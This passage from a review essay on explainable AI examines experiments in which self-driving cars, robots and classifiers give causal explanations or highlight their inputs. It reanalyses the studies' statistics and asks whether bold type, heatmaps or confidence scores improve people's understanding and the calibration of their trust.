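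So the study's main positive finding about trust is shaky, and its null result for bold type is even less informative than it looked. With the same assumed correlation, the interval for people who had seen the bold type widens to between −0.42 and +0.33 points. Gyevnar and colleagues report trying more complex models, which often failed to converge (the software couldn't reach a stable estimate) and otherwise didn't significantly change the results. They don't say whether any of these models included a term for participants.

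The statement "I am wary of self-driving cars" poses a smaller problem. Agreeing with it indicates less trust, so researchers would normally reverse its scores, turning a 5 into a 1, before combining them with the others. They appear not to have done this here. Of the nine statements, this one has the highest baseline in the model, 2.46 against an average of 1.53, which fits its raw average of nearly 4 in the table. If they had already reversed the scores, an average near 4 would mean that participants were hardly wary, but the published paper describes their wariness as high.

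Reversing the wariness scores would only increase the effect of seeing explanations from 0.11 to 0.12 points, but it could matter more for the effect of bold type. If bold type raised trust equally on all nine statements, then without the reversal eight scores would rise and the wariness score would fall, so the average would rise by only seven-ninths of the true effect.

### Conflicting results on the ratings

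Highlighting seems to have affected how people rated the explanations, but the text and the appendix disagree about the direction. According to the text, people rated CEMA's explanations significantly higher when they were not highlighted, and not significantly worse when they were. The appendix gives these coefficients:

| Term in the model of ratings | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: CEMA's explanations, highlighted | 3.31 | 0.08 |
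| CEMA's explanations not highlighted | −0.22 | 0.08 |
| Explanation written by a person | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| Both of the above | +0.17 | 0.11 |

We can add these up to get the average rating for each kind of explanation in each group, for participants with no experience of autonomous vehicles:

| | CEMA's explanations in bold | CEMA's explanations in plain type |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's explanations | 3.31 | 3.31 − 0.22 = 3.09 |
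| People's explanations | 3.31 − 0.16 = 3.15 | 3.31 − 0.22 − 0.16 + 0.17 = 3.10 |

By this calculation, people rated CEMA's explanations 0.22 points higher when they were in bold. CEMA's explanations scored 0.16 points higher than the human ones with bold type and the same without it. This is the opposite of the result described in the text.

One possible reason is that the researchers misread a coefficient. The text cites the −0.22 as evidence that people rated human explanations lower when CEMA's weren't highlighted. But with this model's baseline, −0.22 is the change in the ratings of *CEMA's* explanations when the bold type is removed. The ratings of human explanations change by only about −0.05. The text also pairs the −0.16, which is the gap between human and CEMA explanations in the bold group alone, with a p-value of 0.21. That p-value is for the average gap across both groups, which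 was 0.07 points.

Somebody may instead have swapped the labels for the two groups in the data. CEMA would then be 0.16 points ahead in plain type and 0.02 behind in bold, which matches the text's summary. A misreading seems more likely, because the text relies on the −0.22 itself, but the printed results don't rule out a swap.

The version that Gyevnar and colleagues published in 2024 repeats the disputed sentences and leaves out the appendix with the chart of the ratings. In the earlier version, the chart's caption describes the effect of highlighting as significant but doesn't give its direction. If the data were mislabelled, the chart would be wrong too. Someone would have to check the coding in the original survey files to establish the direction, and until then the result shouldn't count as evidence for or against bold type.

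The size of the effect is also uncertain. Highlighting was significant overall (p = 0.017), but this model too lacks a term for participants, though it uses four averages from each person, one for each kind of explanation in each of two scenes. If each person's averages were correlated at 0.3, the p-value would be about 0.08. The researchers found no significant difference in how highlighting affected CEMA's explanations and human ones (p = 0.13).

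The wording of the explanations affected their ratings much more than bolding did. In the lane-change scene, the average ratings of the 30 explanations ranged from 1.80 to 4.11. The three that every viewer rated scored 2.64, 3.73 and 4.10. The best of these three scored almost 1.5 points higher than the worst, a gap nearly seven times the disputed effect of highlighting.

The comparison between CEMA and people is more reliable. Averaged over both groups, CEMA's explanations scored 0.07 points higher than people's (95% interval −0.04 to +0.18), and swapping the labels wouldn't change this. It's reasonable to conclude that participants liked CEMA's explanations about as much as good ones by non-experts.

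The ratings also make the trust result harder to interpret. The researchers' model of trust controls for how highly each participant rated CEMA's explanations. If bold type made people think better of the explanations, and this made them trust self-driving cars more, the model's estimate of the effect of bold type would leave out that gain. In the model, a participant who rated the explanations 0.22 points higher would score about 0.05 points higher on trust, which is small but more than twice the effect the researchers reported for highlighting. A model without the ratings would give a better estimate of the total effect of bold type.

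### What the bold type marked

Even a large and precise version of this study couldn't show whether highlighting a cause helps, because CEMA's entire explanations were in bold. If every word of "It changed lanes because the other vehicle was slower" is bold, the type distinguishes the sentence from the plain ones around it but doesn't help a participant find the cause within it.

The survey also told participants that the car had generated the explanations in bold. This label might lead some people to believe an explanation more, because they assume the car knows its own reasons, and others to believe it less, because they don't trust the car. If bold type made an explanation seem more important while the label made it seem less believable, the two effects could cancel out and look like no effect.

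Separating the effects of the bold type and the source label would take at least four groups, one with plain explanations, one with bold type alone, one with the source label alone, and one with both. A fifth group would see only the causal words in bold, the version that designers of explanations most need to know about.

### Why the study couldn't measure understanding or calibration

Participants rated how well each statement explained the car's actions. They never had to predict what the car would do next or name the cause of a new manoeuvre, so their ratings measure satisfaction. To avoid biasing the ratings, the researchers didn't tell participants where the car was going. This made it harder to judge explanations that referred to the car's goal, such as reaching its destination sooner.

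The study also could not show whether people's trust was calibrated. The car handled all four scenes competently, so a well-calibrated person had no mistakes to notice, and participants could not accept or cancel a manoeuvre. The statements were about self-driving cars in general, so someone who came to trust this car more might not have changed their answers.

It isn't even clear which answers were right. Participants could agree fully with one of the statements only if they believed that self-driving cars never make a wrong decision. No car meets that standard, so a well-informed person should disagree. If bold type had led more people to agree, it would have made their trust worse calibrated. Whether self-driving cars decide better than experienced drivers depends on the car and the conditions, and the survey specified neither.

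Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that trust remained low after people had read the explanations. Based on comments from several participants, they suggest that people prefer a cautious car to one that takes risks to save time. In one scene, the car turns at a junction without stopping to give way, because a car coming from the left has stopped to let another vehicle pass. The explanation CEMA gives a passenger who asks about this is that stopping would have taken longer. A passenger who cares more about safety than about a few seconds might reasonably trust the car less after hearing that, so the low trust could be a sensible response to an accurate explanation.

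The paper also reports that people's wariness decreased somewhat after they saw explanations. The drop was 0.04 points, but with about 100 people in each group its standard error is about 0.15, so there is no good evidence that wariness changed.

In *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, the lead researcher, Gyevnar (2024), later divided the work on explanations into finding the causes of a decision, explaining them in a way that addresses the user's concerns, and testing how the explanations affect trust. He writes that he has mostly addressed only the first and that CEMA still needs to bring people's trust into line with what the system can do.

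Gyevnar proposes combining CEMA with a large language model that would keep track of what the user knows, ask how much they trust the car, and decide what still needs explaining. In his example, a passenger asks what would have happened if the car had missed a vehicle in the next lane, and the car replies that it stays in its lane when it is uncertain about its surroundings. This answer is more useful for calibration than the cause of a single lane change, because it tells the passenger how the car handles uncertainty. But it could also create false confidence, since a car that has missed a vehicle may not be uncertain.

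## Experiments with causal explanations in vehicles, robots and software agents

If passengers gain nothing from a cause they have noticed in an explanation, putting it in bold won't help them. Experiments that compare explanations with and without a cause therefore give a rough idea of how much it could help to highlight the cause.

### Whether naming the cause helps passengers

*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) reports one of the most detailed of these experiments. In it, 101 people in the UK looked at 24 traffic scenes, each a short sequence of still images, and imagined being passengers in the blue self-driving car. The vehicles drove on the right and followed some invented road signs, which made British driving experience less of an advantage.

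Omeiza randomly assigned people to four groups, each of which read a different kind of caption about what the car was doing in each scene. Everyone then took a quiz on scenes without captions. Ten of the 30 multiple-choice questions asked who had broken a road rule, ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which of four statements best fitted the scene. Someone who guessed every answer would get 7.5 right on average.

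| Captions | What they contained | People | Quiz score (out of 30) | Rating of the captions (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | What the car did and the reason | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why Not | The reason the car didn't do something else | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What If | What would follow if the car did something | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | What the car was doing | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |

*Why Not Explain?*, a shorter account of the same study by Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues, concludes that causal explanations improved people's understanding and performance. The quiz results clearly support this only for the Why Not captions, whose readers scored 4.1 points higher than the What group. The Why group's advantage of 1.7 points could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −0.2 to +3.6. The What If group scored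 slightly lower than the What group, although Omeiza counts What If captions as causal too.

Plain reasons did help in scenes where the car was in a collision, with both the Why and Why Not groups doing significantly better than the What group. The type of caption made no significant difference in scenes where everyone obeyed the rules, perhaps because the images made the reason obvious. But it made no significant difference in near-misses either, even though those scenes were not routine.

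It is also unclear how much of the Why Not group's success came from learning the cause. In one near-miss, a green vehicle pulled out of a side road and the self-driving car stopped. The What caption, "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle," gave the purpose of stopping, so it was a teleological explanation rather than a bare description. The Why Not caption said the car couldn't continue because the green vehicle moved unexpectedly, and added that vehicles on a side road must give way. Knowing that rule could help people in the quiz.

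The rules can't account for everything. In scenes with an emergency vehicle, Omeiza's templates for the Why and Why Not captions both contained a circumstance and a justification, yet the Why Not group still did significantly better. Perhaps it helps to hear which action the car rejected. If so, putting only the other vehicle in bold would emphasise the wrong part of the caption.

People rated the Why captions highest, but the Why Not group was significantly better than the Why group at predicting what the car would do next. A designer who chose between the two based on ratings would therefore have picked the less informative captions.

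None of the captions clearly raised trust. Participants responded to eight statements about autonomous vehicles before and after the scenes, and the change in their responses did not differ significantly between groups. People who did well in the quiz did not gain more trust than people who did badly (correlation 0.04). Agreement with most of the statements fell.

This fall may have been reasonable, since participants had just watched the car have several accidents and near-misses. One participant wrote that they would expect an autonomous vehicle to avoid collisions more often. The questionnaire's wording may also have contributed. Before the scenes, one statement was about having confidence in autonomous vehicles, but afterwards it was about having *increased* confidence. Someone whose confidence was high and unchanged could agree with the first statement and disagree with the second.

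The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each. At that size, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.8 standard deviations. Most benefits of highlighting in lessons are about half that size, so a similar effect on trust could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Short warnings to drivers

*Information vs situation* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Koo and colleagues (2015) in which drivers in a simulator heard a message just before the car braked by itself. The message described the action ("The car is braking"), gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), or did both. Drivers who heard only about the action drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

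A driver can feel the car braking, so describing the action adds little. "Obstacle ahead" gives only the cause, which is more drastic than highlighting it. Since the full message led to the safest driving, leaving out the action may have made driving less safe. On a screen, a designer could keep both parts and put "obstacle ahead" in bold, but we can't tell from the experiment whether drivers would find that less unpleasant.

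A related study by Ha and colleagues (2020) varied how risky the driving situation was, and later authors disagree about what it found. According to Omeiza, explanations that attributed the car's action to a cause produced the most trust when people thought the risk was high. According to Tanevska and colleagues, they produced the least trust at high risk and the most at low risk. Until it is clear which summary is right, the study shouldn't count as evidence for or against giving causes in dangerous situations.

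### Whether people prefer goals or events

The 2025 experiment by Gyevnar and colleagues gives some evidence about whether people prefer explanations that cite the event that led to an action or the goal the action served. First, 54 people watched animated driving scenes and wrote separate answers about what a blue car did, why it chose those actions to reach its goal, what influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then each watched one of the 14 scenes and rated 13 of the explanations, which did not include the plain descriptions of what the car did.

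People rated explanations slightly higher when the researchers had asked the writer about goals or influences than when they had asked about alternative scenes. The request mattered less than whether an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, which was the best predictor of ratings among the features Gyevnar and colleagues examined. Explanations that seemed to do this tended to be rated highly even when the researchers had asked the writer for something other than a goal. It also made no difference whether the writer had been thinking about a self-driving car or an ordinary one.

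People often combined goals and events in their explanations. Of the 986 rated explanations, 73% contained at least two kinds of reason. One person wrote of the blue car, "It stopped for the pedestrians to cross." The phrase "for the pedestrians to cross" contains both the people who made the car stop and the purpose of stopping, so a designer could put it in bold without choosing between them.

Scores varied much more within each kind of explanation than between the two kinds. For the scene with the pedestrians, one explanation about traffic laws and pedestrian safety scored 4.8 out of 5, and one about the waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn scored 4.78. An explanation that the car "just followed the directions" scored 2.06, and another that mentioned only some influence from the zebra crossing scored 2.

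These ratings don't measure how well the explanations help people predict what a car will do. Longer explanations and those with more causes also got higher ratings, but extra detail in causal diagrams led to worse decisions in Kleinberg and Marsh's experiments. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations of the form "if this had been different, the result would have changed" helped people predict the behaviour of simple programs. People may like an explanation that states the car's goal but learn more from one that states what would have changed its behaviour.

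People in this experiment rated whether an explanation let them judge when they should and shouldn't trust the car, which is unusually close to a question about calibration. Explanations that referred to goals also scored higher on this question, but people may feel able to judge a car when they aren't. The trust ratings were strongly correlated with the quality ratings (between 0.62 and 0.65), so both may partly reflect how much people liked the explanation overall.

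Highlighting goals may have drawbacks. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a phrase such as "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" could encourage people to think of the car as human, and that a company could use such language to divert attention from its responsibility for an accident. Goals are also harder for passengers to check than events.

### Marking what the car has seen or what it is reacting to

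A designer can have the car's screen outline every object the sensors have detected, or only the one that made the car act. Suppose a car brakes near a cyclist, two parked vans and a child at the kerb. If the screen outlines all four, the passenger learns that the car has detected them but not which one it is braking for. If it outlines only the child, the passenger learns the reason for braking but can't tell whether the car has classified the cyclist as harmless or failed to detect them.

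Someone supervising the car needs to know the difference, because a cyclist the car hasn't detected is a reason to take over. Thin grey outlines on everything the car has detected and a bright one on the child would show both. To find out what the bright outline adds, researchers would have to compare this display with one that has only grey outlines and one that has the bright outline on a van instead.

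Several earlier displays coloured or marked parts of the road scene, but they weren't used to test this difference. Omeiza says Colley and colleagues used augmented reality (computer graphics laid over the view of the road) to show how the car classified the whole scene, or to mark pedestrians and where they were likely to go. Omeiza describes these displays as a way to call attention to risky road users. A risky pedestrian isn't necessarily the cause of what the car is doing, since the car may be braking for a traffic light.

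A display can also show the car's level of uncertainty. Omeiza reports that A. Kunze and colleagues (2019) did this with a heartbeat animation, and that it helped operators calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation. Operators who see that the car is uncertain know to be careful. If the display instead outlines the car's reason for braking, they know to be careful only if they can see that the reason is wrong.

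*From Black Box to Transparency* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared three displays in a driving simulator. One gave no information about the car's state, one gave basic status information, and an "enhanced" one showed the car's intentions and reasoning in detail. Each of 29 people experienced all three while the car drove itself through a city. During the drives, the vehicle in front suddenly slowed and a pedestrian stepped into the road. The researchers recorded where people looked and whether they braked, and asked them about trust and usefulness.

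The enhanced display raised ratings of usefulness by 28.5% and increased trust in how well the system works. People's pupils were on average 15.3% smaller, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign of less mental effort. Without any display, people looked around least and seemed to stop monitoring the car properly.

This is evidence for giving people more information, but not for highlighting the cause. The enhanced display added content the others lacked, so it could have done better even if nothing on it stood out. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, and a display with more on it may be brighter. The rise in trust isn't evidence of better calibration either.

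Tanevska and colleagues also varied the amount of information in an online study with 206 drivers. Half saw a display like an ordinary navigation screen, and the other half saw everything the car was processing and what it was about to do. This difference had a significant effect on trust and comfort. The researchers had based the two displays on a workshop in which some participants wanted the car to communicate explicitly only in an emergency, while others wanted to be able to see its reasoning at any moment.

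One scene in that study shows a limit of marking objects. A car on an empty suburban street suddenly slows to 20 km/h before a school comes into view from behind some trees. While the car is slowing down, the passenger's view contains nothing to outline. The display would have to add the cause, as a line of text or a symbol for the school, instead of highlighting something the passenger can already see.

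### When a car that drives well gives the wrong reason

An outline or a bold word can also mark the wrong thing. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how people react when a car drives correctly but explains itself incorrectly. They showed 232 people videos from a simulator, each 10 to 30 seconds long, in which the car gave its explanation aloud and on the dashboard. Each person watched nine scenes three times, and only the explanation changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the explanations were:

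- **Accurate:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- **Wrong action and reason:** "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, people said whether they would rather rely on the car or take control in that situation, and rated three other things from 0 to 10:

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
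|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between the three versions were highly significant. A wrong reason alone lowered confidence in the car's driving by about 1.5 points, although the driving was the same. When the car also named the wrong action, people's confidence was about half a point lower if that action would have caused an accident than if it would have been harmless.

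Kaufman and colleagues call the loss of confidence surprising, because the car always drove well. Whether losing confidence was a mistake depends on where the explanation came from. If the car's vision software had mistaken the pedestrian for a cyclist, the error would be evidence about a part of the system that matters for safety, but if a separate program had used the wrong word, it would be evidence only about that program.

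Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 90% chance that a car's vision software is good. Good software leads to a wrong explanation 2% of the time and poor software 20% of the time. After one wrong explanation, the chance that the software is good falls to

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.02}{0.9\times 0.02+0.1\times 0.2}\approx 47\%.$$

But if the mistakes come from a separate program and are equally common whether the vision software is good or poor, the chance stays at 90%. A passenger usually can't tell which case applies. The car's designers could make explanations faithful, so that a mistake in an explanation reliably indicates a mistake in the system.

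The experiment probably exaggerates the effect an occasional wrong explanation would have on the road. Two-thirds of the videos had a wrong explanation, and people saw the same scene with different explanations, which would have made the mistakes easier to notice. They also reported what they would prefer rather than deciding whether to take control of a moving car. Every video had an explanation, so the experiment didn't test whether an accurate one is better than none.

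Kaufman and colleagues used spoken and written explanations without highlighting, but their results suggest that highlighting could both help and harm. If the word "cyclist" were in bold, more passengers would probably look for a cyclist and notice that there wasn't one. That would help them if the car's vision had failed, but it could needlessly reduce their trust if only the wording was wrong. The mistakes in these explanations were also unusually easy to spot, because they named things that weren't there rather than real events that hadn't affected the decision.

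### Robots and game-playing agents

Robots often follow long plans, so a designer has to decide which steps to explain. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, pick out the steps where the choice of action matters most. In their example, a robot crosses a grid of squares. It moves as intended 90% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. At one square, the expected remaining distance is 6.67 squares. It would be 5.56 from the next square to the east and 10.00 from the next square to the south. Choosing each direction therefore gives an expected distance of

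$$\text{east: } 0.9\times 5.56+0.1\times 6.67\approx 5.67, \qquad \text{south: } 0.9\times 10.00+0.1\times 6.67\approx 9.67.$$

The gap between the best and worst choice is 4 squares. If the gap is larger than a threshold the user sets, the program treats the step as critical and explains it.

Chen and colleagues asked 100 people to rate explanations of routes on three maps. People said they understood a move better when the explanation gave a reason for it. When the reason was that the move led to the shortest route, they also had more trust that the explanation was correct. Explaining only the critical steps saved time, but it lowered ratings of both understanding and trust compared with describing the whole route, even when people read that the other choices made no difference.

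Highlighting could be a useful compromise here. The program could show the whole route with the critical steps in bold, so that people in a hurry could read only those and others could check the rest. The experiment didn't test that version, and it measured only how well people thought they understood the route.

A cause may also be misleading on its own. *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023) studied how to explain a failed mission, using videos of robots inspecting a site. Including the mission's history increased people's trust and confidence and helped them keep an accurate picture of the robot, but only if the explanation also included context. Some explanations without context made people confident when they shouldn't have been. For instance, "The robot turned back because its battery was low" could suggest a faulty battery to someone who doesn't know that the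 robot had just made a long detour around a blocked door. Bolding "its battery was low" might strengthen that impression.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) also uses causal diagrams, to explain a software agent that learned by trial and error to play MicroRTS, a simple war game. The program replays many games and records how many units of each type both sides have. For each pair of unit types, it estimates how changing the number of one would change the number of the other, with the remaining counts held fixed. It draws an arrow between them if the 95% interval for the effect excludes zero. Another kind of diagram shows the strength of each arrow at a particular moment in a game.

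A designer could use those strengths to make the most important arrows thicker or brighter. But like CEMA, the program can't identify a cause that isn't among its recorded features. In MicroRTS, these features are the numbers of units, not their positions. If the agent builds more defenders because enemy units are close to its base, the diagram might show the number of enemies as the cause, and a thick arrow would make that mistake more prominent.

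Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to use the diagrams, in a study they describe as exploratory and qualitative. They conclude that the participants found the tool useful for inspecting high-level strategies. Such studies can help designers improve a display, but they can't show that it works. If all five experts in a small study called a diagram useful, the 95% interval for the share of all such experts who would agree would still run from about 48% to 100%. If the five also rated two versions, and the differences between their ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points. On a five-point scale, that could hide almost any effect that highlighting is likely to have.

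More experts would narrow the margin of error, but researchers would still need to test whether highlighted arrows help experts predict the agent's next move. Interviews with a few experts are more useful for finding faults, because even one person misreading an arrow shows that the diagram can be misread.

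## Experiments that highlight the inputs behind a prediction

Many AI systems are *classifiers*, which sort things into categories, such as whether a review is favourable or whether an X-ray shows a lung lesion. A classifier can explain its answer by marking the inputs that most influenced the answer. It can colour words in the review or lay a *heatmap* over the X-ray, with the strongest colour on the most influential areas. Researchers call this *feature attribution*.

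In the simplest classifiers, the marks follow directly from the arithmetic. Suppose a program gives each word in a beer review a weight and adds the weights up. A review reads "Looks great but tastes flat and sour." If "great" counts for +1.2, "flat" for −0.9, "sour" for −1.1 and the other words for nothing, the total is −0.8. The program turns this into a probability with the formula

$$P(\text{favourable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{total}}},$$

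which gives 31%, so it calls the review unfavourable. A display of the reasons for this answer would colour "flat" and "sour". It could also put "great" in a second colour, as evidence for the other answer.

Neural networks have no such simple list of weights, so separate software estimates how much each input mattered, and the estimate can be unfaithful. Even a faithful highlight shows only what influenced the classifier, which may not be a cause in the world. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) cites an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). A classifier treated snow in a photo as a sign of a wolf, so it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf. Snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, but highlighting it shows the user which photos this classifier is likely to get wrong.

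Most experiments compare predictions shown with highlighted inputs to predictions shown without highlights. Only people who see the highlights learn what influenced the classifier, so these experiments reveal a cause and highlight it at the same time.

### Faithful marks, random marks and no marks

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) included a group who saw random words highlighted. This group is similar to the third group in the ideal experiment, who see bold type on words that don't name the cause.

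Participants imagined that they were looking for offensive tweets on a company's social media pages. They first judged 15 tweets without a classifier's help. Then they judged 15 tweets described as "very similar", with a classifier's answer beside each one. The two sets were identical, so the researchers could see which judgments people changed.

The three classifiers had accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The researchers trained the last one on reversed labels, so it labelled almost every offensive tweet harmless and vice versa. They tested each classifier with no words highlighted, with the four words that influenced it most highlighted in colour, and with four random words highlighted in colour. The tweets averaged about 15 words.

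The researchers checked the faithful marks by giving the classifiers only the four coloured words. The classifiers repeated their original answers at least 97% of the time with the faithful words and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones. The random words were therefore poor explanations, but they still carried some information.

The analysis covered 286 people, or about 32 in each of the nine groups. Their average scores on a 19-item trust questionnaire were:

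| Classifier's accuracy | No marks | Faithful marks | Random marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Marks didn't raise reported trust in any of the classifiers. Both faithful and random marks lowered trust in the best classifier. With the 76% classifier, only random marks lowered it significantly. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a program to reason as they do, and are disappointed when the coloured words don't match their own reasoning.

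This design gives some evidence about calibration because the classifiers differed in capability, so we can see whether people trusted the more accurate ones more. They did, with or without highlighting, probably because they had already judged the same tweets and could tell when the classifier was wrong.

Faithful marks may have made trust follow accuracy less closely. Without marks, people trusted the 97%-accurate classifier 0.4 points more than the 76%-accurate one. With faithful marks, the gap was 0.1. The groups are too small to establish this difference, but the results give no sign that faithful marks improved calibration. The comparison with the 3%-accurate classifier is less useful, because people are unlikely to overtrust a program that is nearly always wrong on an easy task.

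People's behaviour did not always match the trust they reported. With the 97% classifier, people who saw faithful marks reported less trust than those who saw none, yet they changed a right answer to the classifier's wrong one more often, in 36% of possible cases compared with 6%. But this classifier made only about one mistake per set of tweets, so each person had at most about one chance to be misled.

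The 76% classifier made three or four mistakes per set, which gives a somewhat better picture of reliance:

| Marks on the 76% classifier's answers | Switched to its right answer | Switched to its wrong answer | Dropped a wrong answer they had shared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 11% | 5% |
| Faithful | 27% | 12% | 9% |
| Random | 19% | 13% | 19% |

The gap between how often people followed right advice and wrong advice was 22 points with no marks, 15 with faithful marks and 6 with random marks. Random marks seem to have made people reconsider some mistakes they shared with the classifier, but also made them less willing to accept its corrections. Papenmeier and colleagues describe these measurements as ambiguous and highly variable, so the results are weak evidence on their own.

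Participants also rated how well they felt they understood the classifier. With the 97% classifier, ratings were highest among people who saw no marks (4.1 out of 5, against 3.9 with faithful marks and 3.7 with random ones). Nobody had to predict the classifier's answer to a new tweet, so we don't know whether the marks improved actual understanding.

### Confidence scores as an alternative

A classifier can also show how likely its answer is to be right. This *confidence score* is directly relevant to deciding whether to accept the answer, but it doesn't identify causes.

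Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of information. Participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each fact was shown with how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, participants made 40 predictions. Each time, they answered alone first, then saw information from the AI and chose between its prediction and their own. They gained five cents for a right final answer and lost two cents for a wrong one.

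In the first experiment, 72 people took part in eight versions of the task, half of which showed confidence scores. Each score gave the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people, and the scores matched its real accuracy well. People who saw the scores chose the AI's prediction more often overall (p = 0.035). The increase came when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and when its confidence was below 60%, they seemed to choose its prediction slightly less often than people without scores. People without scores relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence.

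The second experiment replaced the scores with coloured bars. Orange bars marked facts that pointed towards a high income, blue bars marked facts that pointed towards a low one, and longer bars meant more influence. The bars had no detectable effect on how often people switched to the AI's prediction (p = 0.66), and people didn't rely on the prediction more when it was more likely to be right.

In principle, the bars contained the same information as the confidence score. If the orange and blue bars nearly cancel out, the prediction is close to a guess. But people may look only at the longest bar. Suppose marital status adds 1.0 in two cases and has the longest bar in both. In the first, occupation and education add another 1.2, and the formula for the beer reviews gives a 90% chance of a high income. In the second, education and working hours subtract 0.9, and the chance is 52%. Bold type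 on marital status would look equally convincing in both cases.

The evidence on the bars is weak because only nine people saw them. Zhang and colleagues recruited these nine separately and compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment. With groups that small, two group averages would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The finding that confidence scores improved calibration is better supported because it came from a randomised comparison of two groups of 36 people.

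Better-calibrated reliance didn't make the final answers more accurate. In the first experiment, people working alone were right 65% of the time on average, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Unlike the nurse, who judged some cases better than the fracture program, people were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. They therefore had little to gain by overruling it when its confidence was low, and they usually agreed with it anyway when its confidence was very high.

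Zhang and colleagues measured what people did rather than their attitudes, so the results concern reliance more than trust. A confidence score helps only if it is accurate. If a classifier's confidence score is 90% in cases where it is right 60% of the time, showing the score would encourage overreliance.

### When highlighted words made wrong advice more persuasive

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In the ones that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, however, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone did so 87.0% of the time. With a gap of 36 points between person and AI, accepting ten percentage points more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, should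 raise a person's accuracy by about 3.6 points. An explanation could therefore seem useful just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered law-school admission questions on logical reasoning. The display coloured the influential words in the reviews and gave written explanations for the logic questions. The comparison groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence.

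People working with the AI did better on all three tasks than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A pilot experiment suggests how this can happen. Three groups of 50 people each judged 50 beer reviews. One group saw only the AI's answer and confidence, one also saw the words supporting that answer in colour, and one saw the words for both possible answers in different colours. Colouring only the supporting words led people to accept more wrong answers. One review began favourably and ended badly, and a reader who saw the opening sentence coloured could easily have stopped reading there.

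Colouring the words for both answers reduced this effect, probably because it gave people a reason to consider the alternative. But people who saw both did slightly worse overall than those who saw only the supporting words. Bansal and colleagues then tried colouring the words for both answers only when the AI was unsure. This may have made people's reliance on the AI more appropriate, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

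### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The results were better in two experiments with professionals, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards, with about ten seconds for each. Every worker saw an AI-generated quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Half the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of possible defects. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the same kinds of help.

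The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points on the circuit boards (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 points on the X-rays (1.1 to 8.3). Both groups had the same AI, so its accuracy can't explain the difference.

However, the heatmaps also showed where the AI had detected a possible defect, while workers who saw only a score, such as 60, knew just that it had detected one. A fairer test of highlighting alone would give the score-only group the location in words, such as "possible missing part, top left".

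The AI was also very accurate on the boards, making about five mistakes in 200 images, judging by the published rates. If the workers were less accurate than the AI, a heatmap could have helped by leading them to accept more of its right answers, without helping them catch wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues expected both kinds of improvement, but the overall gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

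These experiments also differ in how easily people could check the advice:

| Study | What was marked | How people could check the answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Words in a tweet | Read about 15 words | No rise in reported trust |
| Zhang and colleagues | Facts about a person | They couldn't look up the income | No detectable change in reliance |
| Bansal and colleagues | Words in a review | Read the rest of the review | More acceptance of right and wrong answers |
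| Senoner and colleagues | Areas of an image | Look closely at the marked spot | Better performance |

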